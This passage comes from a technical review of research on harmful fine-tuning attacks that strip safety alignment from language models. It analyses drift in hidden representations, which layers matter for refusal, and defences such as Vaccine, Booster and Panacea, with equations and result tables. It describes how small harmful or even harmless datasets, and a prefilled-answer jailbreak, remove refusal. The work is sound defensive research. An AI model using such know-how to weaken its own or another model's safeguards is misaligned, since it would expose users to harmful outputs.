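A rough calculation suggests that a threshold alone can't explain the Qwen results, although it fits the answers given without reasoning quite well. Suppose the model gives an aligned answer whenever some internal score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell from 87.8% in the control to 57.4% at 75% harmful data and 44.8% at 100%, which implies that the average score fell by 0.98 and 1.30 respectively.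 The first drop is 75% of the second, which is close to the internal shift of 71%.

With reasoning on, 96.6% of the control's answers were aligned. If reasoning only raised every score by the same amount, drops of 0.98 and 1.30 would reduce that share to about 80% and 70%, but the actual shares were about 95% and 84.5%. So reasoning must have counteracted much of the change, not just moved every answer further from the threshold.

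The drift account might still hold if researchers measured drift at a later token. When a model reasons first, its answer begins from the vector at the end of the reasoning, not the one at the end of the prompt. Drift and behaviour would agree again if the 75% model's vectors at that later point were close to the control's along the relevant direction, but would still disagree if the vectors had moved as far as they had at the end of the prompt. For a fair test, researchers would need to choose the direction and layer before looking at the answers, because with thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers they could almost always find some movement that matches the behaviour.

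## In which layers is the drift largest?

The largest drift appears anywhere from the middle of the network to its end, depending on the model and the measure. Its location doesn't show where the damage starts, because changes in each layer affect all later layers. In Llama-2, the most studied model, the layers that seem to matter most for safety come before the ones that drift most.

### Measurements at each layer

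Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction at several points during ten epochs of fine-tuning. In the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction tended to rotate more in deeper layers. In Qwen2-7B it rotated most in the middle layers, though it also rotated a lot near the output. In all three models, much of the rotation happened in the first epoch and little in the last five. Du and colleagues attribute this to the high initial training loss, which produces large weight updates.

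The models in this experiment lost most of their safety even though they were trained only on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday dialogues from Alpaca, with no attack in the data. Averaged over six sets of harmful prompts, four of which used jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2, from 6% to 71% in Llama-3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. The losses were similar in size even though the rotation peaked at different depths, so the depth of the peak is a poor predictor of how much refusal a model loses. Du and colleagues also ran a version with 100 harmful examples but didn't measure rotation there, and an explicit attack might produce a different pattern of rotation across layers.

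Asif and Amiri measured five of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning with ReFT, which edits hidden representations directly:

| Layer | Alignment | Projected magnitude | Subspace drift | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

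All four measures are worst at layer 16, the exact midpoint of the network, though Asif and Amiri describe the damage as strongest in "mid-to-late layers". They measured nothing after layer 24, so their figures can't show whether drift rises again near the output, where Du and colleagues found the most rotation in Llama models. Asif and Amiri also say that they varied which layer ReFT edits, so each of the five rows might come from a separate model edited at that row's layer. In that case the table would show where an edit does the most damage, not how drift changes from layer to layer within one model.

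Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate at each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They averaged each prompt's vectors over all its tokens and computed

$$S^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} \rVert_2}{\text{average distance of a prompt from the mean of its own class}}$$

In the aligned model, this ratio was higher in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the ratio in most layers, and more so when the data included harmful examples. The harmful score was 3.1 after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone and 40.4 when 5% of the data was harmful.

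Tan and colleagues also generated answers from the vectors at intermediate layers, skipping the layers above. At about layer 20 and later, the aligned model refused nearly every harmful prompt. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful data, it refused fewer than 20% even at layer 30. This suggests that a tendency to refuse normally forms well before the output and that harmful fine-tuning removes it from the intermediate layers.

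The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the complete model's answers, though. Even with 20% harmful data, the highest share tested, the harmful score was only 51, so about half of the final answers were harmless. Some harmless answers may not have been refusals, and skipping layers makes the text less fluent, so the two figures may measure different things. The refusal test was also crude, because it searched for keywords that included "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee" as well as "I cannot assist".

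Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with over 90% accuracy at every layer of three aligned models, so they did not help locate where the separation begins. Because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from BeaverTails, the probes may partly have learned the style of each dataset.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning | Measure | Largest change |
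|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2, Llama-3 | LoRA, harmless data | Rotation of the refusal direction | Late layers |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2 | LoRA, harmless data | Rotation of the refusal direction | Middle layers |
| Asif and Amiri | Llama-3.1 | ReFT, probably ten harmful examples | Subspace drift at five layers | Layer 16 of 32 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2 | LoRA, harmless data with and without harmful examples | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts | Drop in most layers |

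Some of the disagreement must come from the models, since Du and colleagues used the same procedure on Llama and Qwen and got different profiles. The type of training probably matters too, because their LoRA updates changed only the attention weights, while ReFT changes no weights.

The measures can also give different results for the same model. Suppose the refusal direction at a middle layer is (4, 0) and an attack changes it to (4, 2), a rotation of 27°. If later layers double the original difference between harmful and harmless prompts but leave the attack's change as it is, the direction becomes (8, 2) instead of (8, 0). The rotation is now only 14°, although the distance between the original and changed vectors is still 2. This could produce a peak at layer 16.

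Rotation can also grow with depth without any further damage in the later layers. At the last prompt token, late layers increasingly represent the first word of the answer. In a simplified example, the first coordinate of the refusal direction reflects the content of the request, the second reflects whether the answer will start with "Sorry", and the attack removes the second. This rotates a middle-layer direction of (3, 1) by 18° and a late-layer direction of (1, 5) by 79°. The late-layer direction rotates more because more of it depended on the answer's first word. This might explain the pattern in the Llama models, although nobody seems to have tested it.

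Separation can change without any rotation. Tan and colleagues' plots of layer 26 show harmful prompts moving closer to harmless ones and scattering more widely after fine-tuning. Wider scatter lowers their separation ratio even if neither group's average moves.

### How drift accumulates through the network

The drift measured at a layer combines movement inherited from earlier layers with the effect of changes to the layer's own weights, and the inherited part can become the larger of the two. Suppose an attack changes only layer 5 of a 32-layer model, and each later layer increases the inherited movement by 8%. After 27 more layers, the movement is about eight times as large as it was after layer 5. The drift is then largest at the last layer, even though the attack did not change that layer's weights.

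Vectors also get longer with depth, so a large absolute distance in the last layers may be a fairly small disturbance. Llama and Qwen models rescale the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block reads it, so the effect probably depends on how far the vector moves relative to its length. Accumulated changes from earlier layers can explain the rotation that Du and colleagues found, but longer vectors can't.

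### Which layers to disturb during safety training

A layer can move a long way without mattering much for refusal, so some researchers have disturbed chosen layers and measured the effect on safety. Liu and colleagues did this with Targeted Vaccine, or T-Vaccine, a modified version of the defence in *Vaccine*. The original method adds a disturbance to the hidden representations during safety training and teaches the model to give the safe answer anyway. The disturbance at layer $l$ is

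$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lVert g_j\rVert_2^2}}$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to that layer's representation, meaning the direction in which a small movement raises the loss fastest. The number $\rho$ sets the total size of the disturbance.

Liu and colleagues varied how many of Llama-2-7B's layers they disturbed, starting from the first, and then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, when they disturbed about the first 20 layers, and was 23.75 when they disturbed all 32. They concluded that disturbing the last layers made the defence worse.

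To choose layers without trying every combination, they measured how sensitive each one was to harmful text. They ran harmful prompts with harmful answers through the model and took the size of the gradient at each layer, which they turned into a probability:

$$s_l = \lVert \nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} \rVert_2, \qquad p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $e_l$ is the representation at layer $l$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the error in predicting the harmful answers. In a model with three layers whose gradient sizes were 6, 3 and 1, a single draw would pick them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The last ten layers of Llama-2 had much smaller gradients than the first 20, so T-Vaccine rarely picks them. At each training step, it draws eight layers, disturbs and updates them, and freezes the rest. It recalculates the probabilities every 200 steps from a set of 200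 harmful examples.

The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with harmful examples:

| Share of harmful data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| *Vaccine*, all layers | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine, eight layers per step | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

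T-Vaccine did better than the original Vaccine at every share of harmful data, with similar accuracy on the film reviews, and it cut peak memory from 34 to 23 gigabytes. It also had a lower harmful score when the harmless data were news articles (9.6 against 27.5) or maths problems (18.0 against 34.3). In Gemma-2-2B, the harmful score fell from 34.1 to 25.6. In Qwen2-7B, all three methods scored between 2.4 and 2.7, so the comparison can't show which layers matter there.

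It is less clear that the choice of layers caused the improvement. T-Vaccine also freezes most of the network at each step, which could help by itself. Liu and colleagues don't report a version that draws its eight layers uniformly at random, which would separate the two effects. Scores also vary widely between neighbouring settings. Raising $\rho$ from 4 to 5 lowered T-Vaccine's harmful score from 19.8 to 10.6, and raising it to 6 brought the score back up to 16.6. That nine-point drop is as large as the gap between disturbing 20 layers and disturbing 32. The number of layers drawn at each step mattered less. Drawing five layers gave a score of 20.4, and drawing eight to 17 gave scores between 14.2 and 15.8.

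The gradient rule has another problem, which mirrors the accumulation of drift. A small disturbance at layer 5 passes through 27 more layers before it affects the answer, and each can amplify it, while one at layer 31 has almost no chance to grow. Early layers can therefore have large gradients even if no part of the network specialises in safety.

Let $\delta_l$ be the movement of a prompt's vector at the start of layer $l$, and let $h_l$ be the gradient of any chosen loss with respect to that vector, both taken over all tokens. For small movements, $h_l^{\top}\delta_l$ estimates how much the movement changes that loss. In the example where only layer 5 changed, this product is the same at every later layer:

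$$h_l^{\top}\delta_l \approx h_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}, \qquad l > 5$$

By the end of the network, the drift has grown eightfold, while the gradient along it has shrunk to an eighth of its size. A researcher would therefore pick the last layer when looking for the largest drift but an early layer when looking for the largest gradient, even though the underlying change is the same. Tracking the product of drift and gradient from layer to layer would be a better way to find where damage originates, because the product changes only where the new weights have an effect.

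Fine-tuning can change the last layers a lot, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling them "safety-irrelevant". Small gradients mean only that small disturbances in those layers have little effect. In the chat version of the same model, Leong and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal dropped only after layer 19 following an explicit attack.

### Other ways of finding safety-critical layers

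In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed a change to the weights during fine-tuning that would raise the model's error on harmful answers as steeply as possible, and added it afterwards. This lowered the harmful score from 44.3 to 20.1 in Llama-2-7B, from 39.6 to 10.7 in Gemma-2-9B and from 14.1 to 5.2 in Qwen2-7B. To find which layers were important after an attack, they added up the absolute size of the change in each layer. It was largest in the early layers of Llama-2, the middle and final layers of Gemma-2, and the last layers of Qwen2.

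In the two models that both Wang and colleagues and Du and colleagues studied, this repair was largest in different layers from those where the refusal direction rotated most. In Llama-2, the direction rotated most in late layers, but the repair was largest in early ones. In Qwen2, the rotation was largest in the middle layers and the repair was largest in the final ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different training data and different safety training. Wang and colleagues also applied the repair to all layers at once. They didn't test whether repairing only the early layers of Llama-2 would have been enough, and a layer with a large change may not be the one that restores safety.

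They compare their result for Llama-2 with six earlier methods, including T-Vaccine:

| Test, mostly on Llama-2-7B | Layers it points to |
|---|---|
| Repairing neurons that are important for safety | 8 to 11 |
| Training probes to recognise harmful answers | Around 10 |
| Disturbing layers during safety training (T-Vaccine) | First 20 or so |
| Finding where an aligned model starts to treat normal and malicious prompts differently | About 10 to 20 |
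| Disturbing attention modules and measuring the damage | 0 to 12 |
| Switching off safety neurons | First 10 |

Wang and colleagues see broad agreement that the early and middle layers matter most. Most of the ranges include or come close to layer 10, but together they cover nearly the first two-thirds of the network. The tests also measure different things. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Switching off neurons in the first ten layers corrupts the input to all the later layers, so the model could stop refusing even if refusal is determined at layer 18.

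Du and colleagues tested SPPFT, an existing defence that freezes the layers where an aligned Llama model starts to distinguish malicious prompts. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning should protect the model's safety if it depends on them alone. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on harmless data, SPPFT lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 47%. When 100 harmful examples were added, the rate was 76% with freezing and 67% without freezing. A frozen layer keeps its weights, but fine-tuning can still change the inputs it receives from earlier layers, and later layers can still override its output. The result is therefore stronger evidence against freezing as a defence than against the idea that these layers matter.

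### Restoring one layer at a time

In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues restored refusal in a Llama model by replacing its whole vector at a single layer with the aligned model's. They tried this at different depths in six attacked models, repeating the replacement for every token of the answer. As they moved the replacement deeper, refusal stayed low and then jumped. They define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reached at least half the level they got by replacing the vector at the last layer.

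In all six models, the aligned vector had to be inserted at a later layer to restore refusal after training on 100 harmful examples than after training on the smallest number that made the attack work. This suggests that, with more training, the damage in the upper layers had become serious enough to suppress refusal on its own. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the six models come from only four families, and all four would shift in this direction by chance one time in 16.

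The jump shows where restoration starts to work, which may not be where the damage is concentrated. Replacing the vector at layer 14 removes the effects of all changes in layers 1 to 14 but leaves the later layers damaged. For example, a model might refuse when a score exceeds 2, with its early, middle and late layers adding 1, 2 and 2 to the score. If an attack removes the middle and late contributions, the score falls from 5 to 1. Restoring the vector after the early layers leaves the score at 1, but restoring it after the middle layers raises the score to 3, and refusal returns. The jump occurs in the middle layers, although the attack damaged the late layers just as badly. Restoring only the late layers' original weights would also raise the score to 3.

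To isolate one layer's contribution, researchers would need to restore only that layer's original weights in the attacked model, then separately put the attacked version of the layer into the aligned model. If restoring a single layer brought back refusal and inserting its attacked version removed it, the damage would be local. If no single layer made much difference, the damage would be spread out, or several layers would each be enough to suppress refusal.

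Replacing whole vectors also needs controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines a jailbreak without fine-tuning, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Replacing the full vector at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised refusal from 7% to 97%, but inserting an average vector from harmless prompts also gave 97%. In Phi-3-mini, both gave 100%. Refusal may therefore have returned because the replacement disrupted the jailbreak, not because it restored information about harm. Adding only a harmfulness direction raised refusal to 40% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 47% in Phi-3-mini. Experiments on fine-tuned models should therefore include comparisons like those of Lee and colleagues, who also tested aligned vectors from other harmful prompts and from harmless ones.

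*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), which compares several ways to make models unsafe, describes a narrower intervention than replacing the whole vector. It moves only the projection on the refusal direction back towards its value in the aligned model for the same prompt, at different layers and strengths. If this restored refusal at a layer where total drift was small, movement along the refusal direction would matter more there than total drift.

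## What do perturbation-based defences show about the drift account?

If drift causes the loss of refusal, teaching a model to tolerate drift should make it harder to attack. Perturbation-based defences attempt this by disturbing the model during safety training. In most tests, they slow the loss of safety a little but don't prevent it. This is weak support for the drift account for two reasons. A defended model may be safer before the attack begins, and if it does resist the attack, it may be drifting less or tolerating the same drift better.

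### How Vaccine works

Vaccine trains a model to keep safe answers likely even when something pushes its hidden representations in the most damaging direction. Huang and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon_l$ is a vector that Vaccine adds to the output of the attention block in layer $l$, $\epsilon$ combines these vectors for all layers, and $\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)$ is the resulting alignment loss. The inner problem is to find the $\epsilon$ of total length at most $\rho$ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights $w$ that keep the loss low under that $\epsilon$.

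An exact search for the worst disturbance would be slow, so Vaccine treats the loss as linear near the current representations:

$$\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)\approx\mathcal{L}(w,0)+\sum_l\epsilon_l^{\top}g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at layer $l$. A disturbance of fixed length raises this sum most when it points along the gradient, which is why Vaccine, like T-Vaccine, uses $\epsilon_l=\rho\,g_l/\lVert g\rVert_2$. Here $\lVert g\rVert_2$ is the combined length of the gradients at all layers.

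For example, if a model has two layers with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), then $\lVert g\rVert_2=5$. With $\rho=0.5$ the disturbances are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), and they raise the loss by about 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5.

Each training step runs the same batch of harmful prompts and safe answers through the model twice:

1. In the first pass, the model processes the batch normally, and Vaccine computes the gradients and the disturbances.
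2. In the second pass, Vaccine adds the disturbances to the attention outputs and uses the gradient of the resulting loss to update the weights.

The finished model runs without any perturbation. The extra pass roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B, but uses only about 0.1 gigabytes more memory.

Putting the worst disturbance back into the linear approximation shows what the method optimises:

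$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(w,\epsilon)\approx\mathcal{L}(w,0)+\rho\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

Vaccine therefore lowers both the alignment loss and the sensitivity of that loss to movement in the representations. It does not simulate harmful fine-tuning, and its objective does not directly limit how far an attack would move the representations.

### Results in 2024

Huang and colleagues compared Vaccine with ordinary safety training in the film-review experiment that introduced drift. The harmful scores were:

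| Share of harmful data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

The Vaccine model was safer at every share, but its harmful score rose by 14.2 points across the range, compared with 11.4 for ordinary safety training. This 2.8-point difference is smaller than its standard error of roughly 4 points, so it doesn't show that Vaccine made the model more fragile, nor does it suggest that Vaccine made it more resistant.

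Most of Vaccine's advantage seems to have existed before the attack. The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 before any fine-tuning, while the ordinary model probably started at about 50. That gap is as large as most of the gaps in the table. On this evidence, Vaccine could simply be better safety training that gives no special protection against drift.

The pattern was similar when Huang and colleagues kept the harmful share at 5% and increased the data from 500 to 2,500 examples. The Vaccine model's score rose by 14.0 points, from 41.4 to 55.4, while the ordinary model's rose by 11.8. Vaccine's advantage was larger after fine-tuning on news articles (11.0 points) and everyday instructions (13.8 points), but only 3.4 points on maths problems, where the attack used at least four times as much data and ran for 50 passes instead of 20.

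The benefit also depended on how the researchers applied LoRA. In their main setup, they merged the safety-training adapter into the model and trained a new adapter on the customer's data. Vaccine then lowered the harmful score from 55.7 to 48.9 on film reviews. When they instead continued training the same adapter on the customer's data, Vaccine lowered the score only from 58.2 to 55.2.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of resistance in *Booster*. They used 5,000 alignment examples instead of 2,000, and both the ordinary model and the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 1.3 after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. With 5% harmful data the scores were 21.9 and 12.1, and with 20% they were 61.7 and 55.2. Since the two models were equally safe without harmful data, a safer start can't explain the whole benefit. Vaccine seems to provide some resistance, but it weakens as the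 share of harmful data grows.

### Changing the strength and direction of the disturbance

If Vaccine works by making the model robust to drift, a stronger disturbance during safety training should give more protection. Huang and colleagues varied $\rho$ and then attacked each model in the same way:

| $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss before the attack | 0.0040 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 | 0.0077 |
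| Alignment loss after the attack | 0.0437 | 0.0300 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 | 0.0071 | 0.0089 |
| Harmful score | 54.4 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Accuracy on film reviews (%) | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 89.0 |

With $\rho$ raised from 0.01 to 1, the attack increased the alignment loss by 0.0028 instead of 0.0397, but the harmful score stayed the same. Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score by ten points, even though the final alignment loss rose slightly.

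This is further evidence against the view that alignment loss links drift to unsafe answers. A small disturbance may protect the memorised alignment answers but not the general tendency to refuse.

Another possible explanation for the safer answers at high strengths is that a strong disturbance makes the model learn less from any fine-tuning data, harmful or not. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.4% to 89.0% over the same range, which fits this explanation.

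Huang and colleagues also replaced the worst-case disturbance with random Gaussian noise. Noise with a variance of 0.001 gave a harmful score of 56.4, no better than the weakest version of Vaccine. Increasing the variance to 0.01 lowered the score only to 53.6 and cut accuracy to 69.6%. With a variance of 1, the harmful score was 16.6, but accuracy was 46.6% on a task with two possible labels, so the model had probably stopped working. The worst-case disturbance gave a harmful score of 44.2 and kept accuracy at 89.0%.

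The random noise was not obviously too weak to help. If it was added to the same attention outputs as Vaccine's disturbance, with a variance of 0.001 in each of 4,096 coordinates, its length for a single token was about 2 in one layer and about 11 across all 32 layers. That is slightly longer than Vaccine's strongest disturbance, yet the noise had no visible benefit. Direction therefore seems to matter much more than length, which fits the evidence that total distance is a poor measure of lost safety.

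### Less drift or more tolerance?

Huang and colleagues explain Vaccine both as producing "invariant hidden embeddings", which implies less drift, and as lowering the model's sensitivity to drift, which implies more tolerance of it. They also found that the model trained with Vaccine drifted less than the ordinary model under the same attack.

The smaller drift doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose an attack moves an ordinary model's vectors by 10 units and each unit adds 2 points to the harmful score, for a total of 20. A defence could halve that increase by reducing the drift to 5 units, or by reducing the effect of each unit to 1 point. It could also do some of both, with 8 units of drift adding 1.25 points each. Drift would then be smaller, but most of the benefit would come from the model's greater tolerance of drift.

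Tolerance might even cause the smaller drift. A layer that learns to give the right output from disturbed inputs may do so by damping the movement that reaches it from earlier layers. If a layer used to double a movement of 0.5 and now passes it on unchanged, later layers receive 0.5 instead of 1.0. The measured drift would then shrink even if the attack changed the weights as much as before.

Huang and colleagues measured each model's drift as the absolute distance from its own aligned state. If Vaccine had shortened the vectors, the same proportional movement would therefore appear as less drift.

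Two experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could attack both models, save many checkpoints and plot the harmful score against drift relative to vector length. If both models follow the same curve, Vaccine works by reducing drift. If the Vaccine model is safer at the same drift, it has greater tolerance. Researchers could also add the same relative displacement to the representations of both aligned models without fine-tuning them. Any difference in refusal would then have to come from tolerance. *Vaccine* and the later evaluations of it discussed here include neither experiment.

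The evidence suggests that reducing drift is not enough on its own. When Lu and colleagues penalised drift directly, Llama-3.1-8B still became harmful while its average drift stayed almost constant. Tolerance fits Vaccine's objective better than reduced drift does, because the objective contains the sensitivity term $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$ and no term for drift. But what the training aims for may not be what makes the model safer in practice.

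### Booster: resisting harmful weight updates

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues proposed a second cause for the loss of safety, which they call harmful perturbation. This is a change to the weights in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely. Their defence tries to make such changes less effective. If $f(w)$ is the alignment loss and $h(w)$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, Booster minimises

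$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert_2}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is how much an attacker would improve the model's prediction of harmful answers with one training step of length $\alpha$. Booster needs three gradients per step: one on safe answers, one on harmful answers and one on harmful answers after the simulated attack step.

For a small step, the term in brackets is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert_2$, so Booster, like Vaccine, penalises the length of a gradient. Booster's gradient measures how sensitive harmful answers are to changes in the weights, while Vaccine's measures how sensitive safe answers are to changes in the representations.

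In its developers' tests, Booster protected the model far better than Vaccine. The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% harmful data:

| Number of fine-tuning examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

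With either defence, an attack needed more examples to do the same damage. An attack with 2,000 examples did as much harm to the Booster model as 1,000 examples did to the ordinary model. Interpolation between the scores suggests that 2,000 examples did as much harm to the Vaccine model as about 1,640 did to the ordinary model. At 2,500 examples, Vaccine's benefit had almost disappeared.

Booster's advantage over Vaccine isn't strong evidence against the drift account, because Booster trained on 5,000 harmful examples from the same source as the attack, while Vaccine used only safe answers. The two proposed causes, drift and harmful perturbation, are also compatible. A harmful weight update changes the representations, so it could be an earlier step in the same process. The evidence for harmful perturbation as a separate cause is weak. Huang and colleagues show that training on harmful answers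 makes the model better at predicting harmful answers, including new ones, while training on film reviews doesn't. But ordinary training on any kind of data should make a model better at predicting more data of that kind.

Booster also depends heavily on its settings. With $\lambda=20$ the harmful score was 5.2, but with $\lambda=100$ it was 77.2, far worse than the 33.7 without a defence. Raising the simulated step $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 8.3 to 72.4. The score was 54.0 with 20 harmful examples in safety training and 5.1 with 50.

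Combining the two defences worked slightly better than using Booster alone. With 500 alignment examples, the average harmful score over the five data sizes was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for both together. If this small gain is real, perturbing the representations, as Vaccine does, gives some protection that Booster's resistance to harmful weight updates doesn't.

### Some examples fail first

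Vaccine and Booster treat all alignment examples alike, but models forget some much more easily than others. Chen, Han and colleagues (*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, 2025) repeatedly tested a model on its own alignment prompts during fine-tuning. They counted a prompt as forgotten if its answer changed from safe to harmful at any test. Adding 10% or 20% harmful data roughly doubled the share of forgotten prompts compared with clean data. Many of the same prompts were forgotten at every share of harmful data tested, and also when the harmless data was news articles or maths problems instead of film reviews.

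The definition of forgetting may exaggerate this consistency. A prompt whose answer is always close to the boundary between safe and harmful could cross it at one test and return at the next, and so count as forgotten in every run. But Chen and colleagues found that perturbing the weights raised the alignment loss more steeply on vulnerable prompts than on other prompts, which suggests a real difference in robustness.

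Their defence first runs a practice attack with Alpaca and 10% harmful data to sort the alignment examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group. It then repeats safety training with the objective

$$f_i(w)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\,\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i=\alpha\frac{\nabla\ell_i(w)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(w)\rVert_2}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the alignment loss on group $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the worst small change to the weights for that group. The value of $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns the safe answers first and learns to withstand disturbance later. At each step, the method draws examples from one group, and it draws more often from whichever group has the higher $f_i$.

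In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the new method lowered the harmful score from 32.9 to 20.0. Without the groups, the score was 26.4. If that version kept the weight disturbance, the disturbance accounted for about half of the benefit and the extra attention to vulnerable examples for the rest. As with Vaccine, much of the advantage appeared even without harmful data, where ordinary safety training scored 23.1 and the new method scored 12.4.

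Every prompt runs through the same altered weights, yet only some answers become harmful, and an average drift distance over all alignment data doesn't show this difference. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how far the representations moved, so the vulnerable prompts may have drifted further, or the same amount of drift may have been enough to make their answers harmful. Measuring drift separately for the two groups would be an easy way to find out, and would avoid comparing two differently trained models.

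### Disturbing the model after the attack

Wang and colleagues concluded that defences applied before fine-tuning aren't durable. When they fine-tuned a Vaccine model on data with 10% harmful examples, its harmful score still rose substantially, though more slowly than the ordinary model's. They then added random noise to the weights after fine-tuning. More noise made the answers less harmful but also reduced accuracy on maths problems, which fell to 0.7% at the highest noise level.

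Their repair method, Panacea, uses a calculated change to the weights instead. During fine-tuning it solves

$$\max_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\lambda\big[h(w+\epsilon)-h(w)\big]-g(w)$$

where $g(w)$ is the error on the customer's data and $h(w)$ is again the error on harmful answers. The best $\epsilon$ is a step of length $\rho$ along $\nabla h(w)$, the reverse of the step an attacker would take. Panacea recalculates $\epsilon$ throughout fine-tuning and uses only the last one. With 20% harmful data mixed into maths problems, the harmful score was 34.8, compared with 67.0 for ordinary safety training and 55.2 for Vaccine. Maths accuracy was slightly higher with Panacea than without it.

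Panacea's success is compatible with the drift account. If the attack moved the representations by changing the weights in a harmful direction, a step in the opposite direction could move them partly back. The random noise result is harder to reconcile with the account, because a random change to the weights is very unlikely to return the vectors to their aligned positions and probably moves them further away. If noise had restored refusal without damaging the model, it would have been good evidence that safety can return while total drift increases. But the noise left the model unable to do maths, so its answers may be harmless because it can't give useful ones. Wang and colleagues don't report drift for either method, so it is unclear whether Panacea restores the original representations or makes the answers safer in some other way.

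The repair also worked less well when the attack used unfamiliar data. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Panacea's harmful score with 10% harmful data was 1.5 when the attack data came from the same source as Panacea's own harmful data, and 41.7 when it came from another source. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, identifies the same gap in research on these defences, since most tests use attacks that resemble the training data.

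### Safer content or more refusals?

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster in a single training step and called the result VaccineBooster. They attacked Llama-2-7B with 500 purely harmful examples, then measured how often the model refused and how harmful an OpenAI moderation tool rated its answers. All three versions refused every test prompt before the attack.

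| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing the representations makes the content of answers safer, while resisting harmful weight updates preserves refusals. If so, measuring only refusal could miss part of what Vaccine does.

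The evidence is too weak to support this division. The comparison used ten prompts and one run per method. Booster refused five prompts and VaccineBooster refused two, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. A second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings refused 40% of the prompts, up from 20% in the first. The test also didn't include an undefended model, so it couldn't measure how much any of the methods helped.

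The claim about content rests mainly on runs of VaccineBooster with stronger perturbations, since Vaccine alone had the worst moderation score. The score barely changed across $\rho=0.5$, 1 and 2 (0.340, 0.352 and 0.329) and was clearly lower only at $\rho=4$ (0.221). Strengthening the Booster term also reduced the score, from 0.362 to 0.283, so perturbing the representations isn't the only way to make content safer.

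### Tests under other attacks

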